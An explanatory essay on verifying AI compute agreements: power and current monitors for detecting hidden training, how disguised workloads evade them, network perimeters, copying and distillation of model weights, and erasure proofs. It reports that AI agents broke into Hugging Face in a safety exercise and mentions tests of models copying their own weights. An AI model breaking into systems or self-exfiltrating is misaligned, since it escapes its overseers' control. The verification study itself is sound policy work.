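Total energy turns out to be a weak guide to total computation. The energy that an operation takes depends on how the chip does it, so the same meter reading is consistent with very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to work out how much hidden computation a perfect meter could fail to exclude. Their worst-case answer is 1.16 times everything the chips could have done in the declared number format. (It can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others.)

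The worst case is an upper limit because it combines several unfavourable values that might not occur together. But the three researchers also found a way of scheduling work that hid at least 41% of capacity. With the strictest additional checks they considered, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for the 100,000 chips in the example, the hidden work could reach nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 15 times the 1% gap.

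Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. This is a fair warning about readings of overall consumption, but rapid fluctuations in the current carry more information. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled the current of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip was updating the weights. Their improved detector still caught at least 99% of training under three of the four methods they used to disguise it as inference.

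That detector had to learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, which is closer to accounting. He recorded the current supplied to an H200 during permitted work and idle time, then had a program flag any current that looked different. On the test day, the program caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

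The monitor depends on its reference recording much as a material balance depends on its opening inventory. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all idle time, so inspectors would know something was wrong. But if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some corrupted recordings, but not all.

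Scaling from one chip to a data centre would also be difficult. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. One false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if 100,000 monitors all behaved like this one, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the signals somehow rather than investigate each chip's alarm on its own. Baker and colleagues note that keeping the account's errors small might require a sensor for every chip, so manufacturers would have to make millions of sensors.

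A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, pause to exchange results and calculate again, roughly once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of honest cases. The most effective disguise avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, disguise raised the computation needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

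These results come from simulations, and no one has confirmed them in a real data centre. The simulated data centre devoted 90% of its peak AI power to one main job, and the test was to tell whether that job was training or inference. Smaller training runs were present in the background in both cases. A meter like this could plausibly reveal that an operator has switched most of a data centre to training, but it would not help detect a run that uses 1% of the chips.

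### Network limits and human sources

Inspectors may not have to recognise training if the network makes it impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but the updates that chips exchange in a large training run are not. Inspectors could then accept the "declared inference" entry mostly because of the wiring, provided they can see that nobody has changed it. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and it would not require access to the operator's code.

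Cankaya and colleagues would instead monitor the connections between the data centre and the outside world. Their proposed device would calculate a hash of everything that passes through, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data are. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the original data behind any of them, to re-run the computation in a trusted facility. An operator could still do secret work inside, but it would struggle to get the results out unnoticed. The device is still a design, but the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

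Baker and colleagues count network taps and power sensors as two of six possible "layers" of verification. A third is security features inside the chips, which could sign a record of each job. That would give the most direct evidence, but such features have a poor track record. In 2024, according to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD.

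The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A witness can reveal a project that no meter detected, though probably not how many FLOP it used. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal team, and that team can shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

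### A yield that rises every year

Even with a perfect account of how chips are used, inspectors could not infer from it how capable the resulting models are. Chemistry fixes how much agent a tonne of precursor can yield, but the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year as researchers find better training methods and better data. Even if inspectors knew for certain that nobody had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which a US executive order temporarily required developers to report their models, developers could train more capable models below that level each year.

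Chemical yields can improve too, but only up to 100%. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for AI training.

Estimates of the speed of this progress differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated it at about threefold a year, which means a developer would need about a third as much computation each year for the same result. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued for between 16-fold and 60-fold.

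Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A developer trying to match last year's best model can often train on that model's answers, but the developer of the best model has no better model to train on. Catching up could therefore be faster than advancing the frontier. The rate of catching up is the relevant one for an agreement that tries to keep a known capability out of reach.

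The effect compounds:

FLOP needed after *n* years = FLOP needed today ÷ (yearly improvement)ⁿ

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column again uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Chips needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
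| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 |

At 60-fold progress, a single chip could do the job in about two weeks. It would be rash to assume that such a high rate could last three years, but even the lowest estimate has serious consequences for the use account. At threefold progress, the 1% gap in the 100,000-chip data centre (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would, after three years, be almost enough compute to reach the capability that the threshold was meant to prevent. At sixfold progress, it would be six times what is needed.

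Nuclear inspectors don't have to plan for the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb to fall from 8 kg this year to 2.7 kg next year and 0.9 kg the year after.

### Revising the threshold

Governments can lower the threshold as methods improve. Baker and colleagues recommend reassessing such limits periodically, and governments could also write a schedule of reductions into an agreement. Cutting the limit by two-thirds every year would keep pace with a threefold annual improvement in methods.

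The schedule would have to roughly match the rate of progress, though, and estimates of that rate vary widely. If governments plan for threefold progress a year and the true rate is sixfold, the limit will be eight times too high after three years. If the true rate is 16-fold, it will be about 150 times too high. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so governments may learn how fast progress has been only after someone releases a surprisingly good small model.

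Lower limits also make every other part of verification harder. Inspectors would have to look for runs on hundreds of chips instead of tens of thousands, and at many more sites, with power meters and utilisation estimates no more accurate than before. A low enough limit would cover universities and small companies doing ordinary work.

Politics could also slow reductions in a FLOP limit. OPCW members listed Novichoks only after a fatal poisoning, even though the change had few commercial costs. But each reduction would outlaw training runs that companies had been free to do the year before, so treaty members that expected to lose from it would have a reason to delay.

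Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement probably cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They want verification to focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before everyone has them. A threshold for this purpose would rise over time because the largest training runs keep growing, whereas one meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular capability has to fall. Unless the parties to an agreement specify which purpose their threshold serves, they will have no way to decide whether it is out of date.

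If defences take longer than expected, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting chip production and perhaps the experiments on new algorithms that use the most computation. Slower chip production would show up in the chip account. Restrictions on experiments would be harder to verify, because the use account is least reliable for small amounts of computation.

### More capability from a finished model

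Computation can also add capability after training. A finished model can often do better on a hard problem if it works through more intermediate steps, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. This is inference, so it does not count towards a limit on training.

The amounts of computation can be large. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every weight. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, or a third of a second on one of the chips in the example. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses a thousand times as much, or about six minutes of chip time. This extra computation can improve the model's answers, whereas a chemical factory cannot strengthen agent it has already made by running for longer.

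Inference can also feed back into training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is technically inference, though its purpose is training. Kimpson's study counted a five-second stretch as training only if it contained a complete weight update, so a long period spent generating attempts would not have counted as training. An agreement would need a rule that such computation counts towards the training total, and inspectors would have to find out what the operator later did with the output.

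Scher and Thiergart expect that future agreements may need to focus on inference or on the stages of training after the main run. They consider inference hard to monitor because inspectors have to know about every running copy of the model, and a copy on chips outside the account would not appear in it.

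## Are model weights like seed stocks?

A seed stock and a file of model weights both store the result of a large effort in a form small enough to carry. Either can be fully restored from a single surviving copy, and a thief can take a copy without leaving a gap in the inventory.

Suppose a developer declares 40 copies of a model, one in each of 40 data centres, and inspectors find all 40. Their count would match the declaration even if an employee had made a 41st copy the week before.

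### How long a copy takes

Consider a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. If the developer stores each one in a single byte (eight bits), the file is about one terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 840 seconds = 14 minutes

At two bytes per weight, copying takes 28 minutes. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the time to seven minutes but usually lowers quality somewhat. The one-byte version fits on a portable drive and takes just under a day to copy even over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have.

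In the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupied 32,000 chips for 90 days, about 9,000 times as long as copying the weights. Copying also needs no AI chips.

Copies can also be the source of further copies. If everyone who had the file passed it on every 14 minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in two hours and 20 minutes. Yeast needs 20 hours for the same ten doublings. The file's growth would stop when people ran out of storage, much as the yeast's stops when it runs out of sugar. (Researchers also test whether an AI model acting on its own can copy its weights to another machine, but that measures the model's abilities, whereas a person with access can copy the file of even the weakest model.)

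Unlike a seed stock, a model can't be regrown from a small fragment. A microgram of yeast can grow into a kilogram, but a thousandth of the weights file is a gigabyte of numbers that nobody can run. Someone missing a small part of the weights might be able to repair the model with further training, but someone with only a small part would have to start almost from nothing.

The significant quantity for model weights is roughly one complete copy, whereas for an organism it is close to zero. Guards protecting an organism therefore have to worry about a smear on a glove, while guards at a data centre are trying to stop between half a terabyte and two terabytes from leaving, which is at least large enough to look for.

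### Differences between a file and a culture

Cultures pick up mutations as they grow, so a laboratory that keeps regrowing from its latest batch may end up with a slightly different organism. A digital copy of a copy is identical to the original, which anyone can check by comparing the two files' hashes. This makes weights more dangerous to lose, because the thousandth copy works as well as the first. It also lets inspectors identify an unaltered copy with near certainty, whereas two samples of the same bacterial strain may differ by a few mutations that an expert has to interpret.

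Weights need chips to run, and they have no source in nature. Many pathogens can be found in wild or farm animals, but an unpublished model does not exist until someone has paid to train it. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Epoch AI's data suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. That total covers many models and experiments, but it suggests that few organisations could afford to make their own first copy.

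The high cost of the first copy helps with accounting. Unlike anthrax, which occurs in nature, every model starts with no copies, so an account that began then would have a reliable opening inventory. Inspectors would have to arrive before training started, however, because developers save copies during training and then send the finished model to many data centres.

Unlike bacteria, weights can also be encrypted, so a thief who copies the file can't use it without the key. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long and fits on a scrap of paper, while the weights fill a portable drive, so encryption leaves a much smaller secret to steal. Ordinary chips also have to decrypt the weights to use them.

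Tying a model to one machine would help with both problems. Harack and colleagues sketch a sealed enclosure around a chip, made of material whose exact physical structure provides the key. Opening the enclosure would change the structure and destroy the key, so the model would run only on that device. They call the idea speculative and don't know whether such an enclosure could survive ordinary wear without locking out its rightful owner.

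Weights also lose value as newer models appear, whereas smallpox virus from the 1950s is no less dangerous for its age. Few people would go to much trouble to steal the March 2023 version of GPT-4 now that a more capable model is free to download. That version scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6 for anyone to download, and it scores about 152, according to Epoch AI.

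The loss is only relative, because an old model can still do whatever it could do when it was new, and sometimes more if its user gives it better tools or more computation. Weights also fall behind only while other developers keep advancing. If an agreement stopped large training runs, a copy stolen on the day it took effect would stay close to the frontier for years, which would make the theft of existing weights more serious.

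### The comparison with a weapon blueprint

In several respects, weights are more like a weapon blueprint than a seed stock. A blueprint is information, so it doesn't mutate or multiply by itself. It is useless without a factory, and someone can copy it without taking the original.

But people need skill to follow a blueprint. Someone holding model weights needs much less, because standard software can load them and the model then performs the task. Weights are like the microbe in this way, since it grows without instructions.

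Blueprints are also easier to memorise than model weights. An engineer who has studied a design may be able to redraw it or explain its main idea in a few sentences. An engineer who leaves an AI company may take its training methods to a new employer, but she cannot take the model without a copy of the weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

Governments control designs by restricting who may receive them. The IAEA's material accounts cover plutonium and uranium, not bomb designs. US export rules restrict technical data about weapons and about technologies with both civilian and military uses. Just Security, a law and security journal, points out that these rules assume separate, identifiable transfers, but a foreign user may be able to get controlled information from a public AI model without having its weights.

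The US Commerce Department has already applied export licensing to particular models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a letter from the department required a licence for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information they might produce. According to the essay, it is doubtful that the department was relying on a specific entry for weights in its control lists, because that entry was to come from a Biden-era rule.

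A licence requirement lets prosecutors punish transfers they know about, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many they have missed. If model weights are like blueprints, an AI inspector therefore has even less to count than if they are like seed stocks.

### Published weights as a natural reservoir

A complete inventory of seed stocks is impossible when the organism also lives in the wild, and publishing a model's weights creates the same problem. Once anyone can download the weights, a list of the copies in monitored data centres gives almost no indication of how many exist.

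The best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

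These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 in November 2025, which would put Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

Nobody can recall published weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. A website can delete its copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies do not expire, and they still work after the developer finds a flaw and releases a safer version. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

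The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues reflects this in practice, since it would halt large training runs but let people keep using current AI. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both available to download, took about four and five times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new runs, respectively. The treaty would therefore stop a developer from training such models again, but anyone with the files could keep running them.

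Natural reservoirs exist whatever people decide, but a model is published only if a company chooses to publish it, so an agreement could forbid further releases. A delay would allow more capable models to be published first. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. If that is still true, a capability that only a few companies have today could be running on gaming computers by the end of next year.

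The lag also limits what a thief gains, since stealing the best closed model gives a lead of perhaps four to seven months over waiting for a free equivalent. This estimate assumes that open models would advance just as fast if their developers had no access to closed ones, but American companies say that some of those developers have been learning from closed models on a very large scale.

### Distillation: recovering abilities without the file

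In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones, without seeing the teacher's weights. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the term originally meant training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible output. It now also covers training on the teacher's text and having the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

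Distillation is common and often legitimate. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) links this accusation to rising tension between Washington and Beijing.

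A later Anthropic report named seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table compares Anthropic's February figures, as Sokhansanj gives them, with later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged later |
|---|---|---|
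| Alibaba | Not among the three accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not among the three accused | 3.4 million, June and July |

The remaining 13 million of the February exchanges were attributed to MiniMax.

The number of exchanges is a crude measure of how much training data was collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed back the answers, so part of this traffic may never have become training data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it holds the account records. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers further allegations from anonymous sources and notes that nobody has independently published logs or training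 data to support them. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

Chinese documents provide better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry with encouragement from Beijing (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The review doesn't show that any particular company used fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

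### How much a student can recover

A thief who steals a model's file gets the whole model, while distillation gives the student some of the teacher's skills, and researchers disagree about how many. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The IAPS paper, which favours government action against distillation, concedes that a teacher's outputs don't always improve the student and may help little with reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj's point about using the teacher as a grader suggests that the outputs could help somewhat with reinforcement learning.

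Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. In July, he noted that DeepSeek had made some of China's most powerful models even though Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. The later figure is 80 times as large and covers just two weeks, which weakens this argument for DeepSeek's newest models but not for those it had already released. He also wrote that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning. Anthropic has since alleged that Alibaba and Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning. If so, they obtained much richer training material than ordinary answers.

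If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, the total would be 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than the weights of the imaginary model. A guard on the weights would not notice, because all of this text would have left the data centre as answers to customers, which are its normal output.

Unlike theft, distillation needs chips for training. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so a student with 100 billion weights would need:

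6 × 10¹¹ weights × 3 × 10¹¹ tokens ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

A thousand of the chips in the earlier examples could do this in about five days, though the developer would first have to train the student to a reasonable standard. A use account might therefore catch distillation. But the extra computation is less than a fifth of the draft treaty's limit, so inspectors would need to know where the training data came from as well as how much computing the developer did.

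Companies can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. It also reported that Zhipu gave up on distilling the Fable model's cyber capabilities because the defences were too strong, and turned to an older model. Anonymous sources told the press that other Chinese developers moved on to OpenAI's models. If so, one company's defences mostly shift the problem to its competitors, and an agreement would have to set a common standard for all of them.

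### Custody of the first copy

Inspectors cannot count hidden copies, so they would do better to watch the places a copy could leave from. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult but may be manageable if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres.

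Harack and colleagues call the boundary around such a site a digital perimeter, meaning that no data can cross it without inspectors noticing. The operator could disconnect the site from outside networks, or let inspectors keep a verifiable record of everything that passes through. Alternatively, equipment at the boundary could encrypt all outgoing files with two keys, one held by each government, so that neither could read a copy without the other's consent.

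All these methods require inspectors to have checked the hardware inside and to control who goes in and out, because a network monitor cannot detect a portable drive in someone's pocket. They also require better security than companies have now. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

Limits on outgoing data are promising because weights are much larger than text. Suppose a data centre sends its customers a million tokens a second. At four bytes each, this is 32 megabits per second. A connection limited to that speed would take three days to carry the one-terabyte file even if it carried nothing else, and customers would notice if their answers stopped for that long. If the weights took up only 1% of the traffic, the copy would take about 300 days.

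By then, at the current lag, an equivalent model would probably be free to download. A data limit can therefore be useful without making theft impossible, as long as stealing the model takes longer than the model takes to become outdated. Under a treaty that froze progress, the model would not become outdated, so a thief could wait 300 days and still have an up-to-date model.

The limit would also have to be much looser at a site that produced video or large amounts of software. Harack and colleagues warn that even inspectors who can see all the data crossing a perimeter won't know everything it means, because an operator could disguise some of it as ordinary output. They recommend combining a perimeter with other checks.

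### Tests of where a model came from

When inspectors find a model, they can compare its hash with those of known models. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would hold each model's hash, developer, test results, and the computation used to train it, including that used to train any earlier models it was made from.

They also propose a way to check which model a chip is running. Inspectors would send the chip a problem that it could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the declared model was already in its memory. Loading a model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running something else would answer too late. If inspectors challenged every declared chip at the same moment, one chip could not solve another's problem. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem, which would have to be quick enough not to disrupt the chip's normal work.

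A hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. To identify a modified copy, inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy tends to stay recognisably close to the original. Both developers would have to let inspectors examine their weights, presumably in a facility that all sides trusted.

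Distillation is harder to prove because the student has its own weights, which need not resemble the teacher's. Inspectors could compare the two models' answers, but similar answers do not prove distillation, since developers may have trained both models on the same public text. Account records or the student's training data would be stronger evidence. Inspectors also have to find a model before they can test its origin, however accurate the test is.

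### Why deletion can be shown for one device only

Inspectors can verify that a particular device no longer holds the weights. The most direct way is to watch someone destroy it. If the owner wants to keep the device, a "proof of secure erasure" may be enough. The verification developer amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, lists this among the supporting technologies that some schemes need. In a simple version:

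1. Inspectors disconnect the device from every other machine.
2. They fill its entire storage with random data.
3. They ask for the data back and check that every bit is correct.

Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that is filled with it and returns all of it has no room left for anything else. Filling a two-terabyte drive takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The proof depends on knowing the drive's true capacity, because a drive with an extra, undeclared terabyte could pass the test and still hold the model.

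The same test cannot show that no other copies exist, because it covers only the object in front of the inspectors and a copy could be on any drive in the world. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can easily show that it has something but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it doesn't. They consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

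Erasing more devices doesn't solve this. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a state has kept a secret copy. They test a thousand declared drives and find them all clean. An honest state would pass this test, but so would a cheating one, because it wouldn't declare the drive that held the copy. Since the result is equally likely either way, the chance of a secret copy is still 20%. Inspectors carried out a similar test in Syria when they verified that all 27 declared chemical facilities had been destroyed.

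Only a record of custody can lower that figure. If inspectors had watched a model since before its training began and had seen nothing large enough to be a copy cross the perimeter, they could be about as confident that no outside copy existed as they were in the perimeter. They could not have that confidence about a model that had spent even a month in an unmonitored data centre. Its developer might not know whether a copy existed either. A company can sincerely declare that it has erased every copy and be wrong because of a forgotten backup, much as the US government was wrong for decades about the smallpox in Bethesda.

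## What an agreement can verify when chips can be counted and weights copied

Nobody can undo a leak of model weights, but a leaked model still needs chips to run. Inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are doing can limit how many copies run at once, and can check whether anyone is training a successor. They are much less likely to find a single running copy, because it needs so few chips.

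### One copy on one server

Take the model with 1.05 trillion weights from the previous section, stored at one byte per weight. Suppose a server contains eight accelerators with 192 GB of memory each:

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB

The weights occupy 1,050 GB, which leaves 486 GB of working space for the text the model is reading and writing. One server can therefore run one copy.

A data centre with 100,000 of these accelerators is equivalent to 12,500 such servers. The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would occupy about a third of it, or 32,000 chips, for 90 days. A single running copy takes up one server, or 0.008% of the data centre.

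An account of how a data centre's computation was used could be accurate enough to reveal the training run and still easily miss the copy. If inspectors cannot explain 1% of the computation, 125 copies could go unnoticed. To notice a single copy, they would have to account for more than 99.992% of the computation.

Counting the chips works better inside a single building, where a careful inspector would notice that eight were missing. But the copy could be running somewhere else. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so this model would need about 16 of them. If all the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 were H100s, the 660,000 in Epoch AI's central estimate would be enough to run about 41,000 copies.

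One copy can also do a lot of work. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each chip, the server could write up to:

8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 1.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 1,500 tokens per second

That is about 130 million tokens a day. Real servers often generate tokens more slowly because the chips have to wait for data from memory. But many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which speeds them up.

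VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. By the arithmetic above, one server could generate about two tokens a second for each of 700 agents. That is slow, but it suggests that a single hidden copy could still do harm.

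### Four cases

The conclusions inspectors can draw depend on whether they can account for the chips and whether the weights have stayed inside a monitored perimeter. In this table, chips are "accounted for" if inspectors know where nearly all of them are and what they are doing. "Large-scale use" means thousands of copies running at once, and "small-scale use" means one or a few.

| Case | New training | Large-scale use | Small-scale use |
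|---|---|---|---|
| Chips accounted for, weights contained | Can rule out large secret runs | Can limit the number of copies | Can be fairly confident that there is none outside declared sites |
| Chips accounted for, weights spread | Can rule out large secret runs | Can limit the number of copies | Cannot rule it out |
| Chips not accounted for, weights contained | Can check declared sites only | Can be fairly confident about the contained model, but not about others | Can be fairly confident about the contained model, but not about others |
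| Chips not accounted for, weights spread | Can check declared sites only | Cannot rule it out | Cannot rule it out |

"Large" in the first column means larger than the error in the use account, and that error can be substantial.

The top two rows differ only in the last column. If a model leaks while the chips are accounted for, inspectors lose their assurance about small-scale use but can still detect large training runs and limit large-scale use. A chip account is therefore useful even for models whose weights are already public. A thief or a government with a leaked model could run it on a server or two, or on unregistered gaming cards, but running 10,000 copies would take a building full of chips.

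The third row is less secure than it looks because a state with hidden chips can train its own model, perhaps by distilling the one that inspectors are guarding. Knowing that no copy has left the building is less reassuring once an equivalent model exists elsewhere.

Open-weight models are in the bottom row today because no international inspector has counted the world's chips and anyone can download the files. For models in that row, governments depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

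A country's position in the table can improve only on chips, because inspectors can find hidden chips years later and add them to the register, but they can't bring weights back inside a perimeter once they have spread. Governments therefore have a reason to secure the weights of their most capable models before they finish the chip register, though the register may be easier to negotiate.

### Detection after the copy

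Late discoveries are still useful in chemical inspection, because inspectors can destroy what they find. Syria's 42 bombs came to light more than 12 years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and destroying them still reduced its stock. Discovering a forbidden model late may be less useful, because its developer could already have copied it to places inspectors will never find.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws lessons from nuclear arms control in his essay *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that an inspection system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

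Inspectors may have very little time. With the 100,000 chips in the example, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit) takes about seven hours, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. Copying the resulting weights takes 14 minutes. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days, and the proposal for US export rules described earlier would require cloud companies to report their customers' use twice a year. A developer could complete either run between two updates or reports.

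Measuring electricity is faster. The simulated meter needed a day of readings to recognise most disguised training, so it would detect the 29-day run near its start, but the seven-hour run would already be over. The sensor that recognised training on a single chip within seconds would be fast enough for both runs if it worked as well across a whole data centre.

Weights saved during a training run remain usable after the run is stopped. If inspectors stop a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 30, the latest saved weights already contain the results of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 33 times the draft treaty's limit. Anyone who has copied those weights can continue training them elsewhere. The perimeter therefore has to be in place from the first day of training, before anyone has reason to suspect a breach.

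Daley's example of an agreement partly avoids the problem. The United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it, and would ban undeclared ones, but they would not limit the size of declared runs. He calls this weaker than a cap but still useful because it reduces the risk of surprise. Inspectors also would not have to wait to see how capable a model became, because a large undeclared run would break the rules from the start.

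He would have the chips or data centres provide evidence during training, and would add a fast procedure for challenges and penalties agreed in advance. The penalties might start with extra inspections and go as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

Independent evaluators inside AI companies could also give early warning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed giving them continuing access to models during training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that neither American nor Chinese rules require this. China's regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a developer.

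Late detection still has some value. The prospect of exposure may deter a government from cheating. If the chips are accounted for, other governments can also try to limit the damage by preventing large-scale use of the forbidden model, although the model would still exist.

### How the proposals divide the work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers the smallest chip clusters of any proposal discussed here. It would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory, to be monitored at a declared site. The hypothetical eight-accelerator server has 1,536 GB of memory, so it would be covered.

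The memory limit is mainly meant to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run across many small clusters, not to catch running copies. A machine with six of the same accelerators would have 1,152 GB of memory, enough to hold the 1,050 GB of weights, and would be exempt as long as its chips together were no faster than 16 H100s. If each weight were rounded to half a byte, three accelerators would be enough.

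Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably not much harder. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that their limit of 16 chips will be challenging to enforce and might have to fall to eight.

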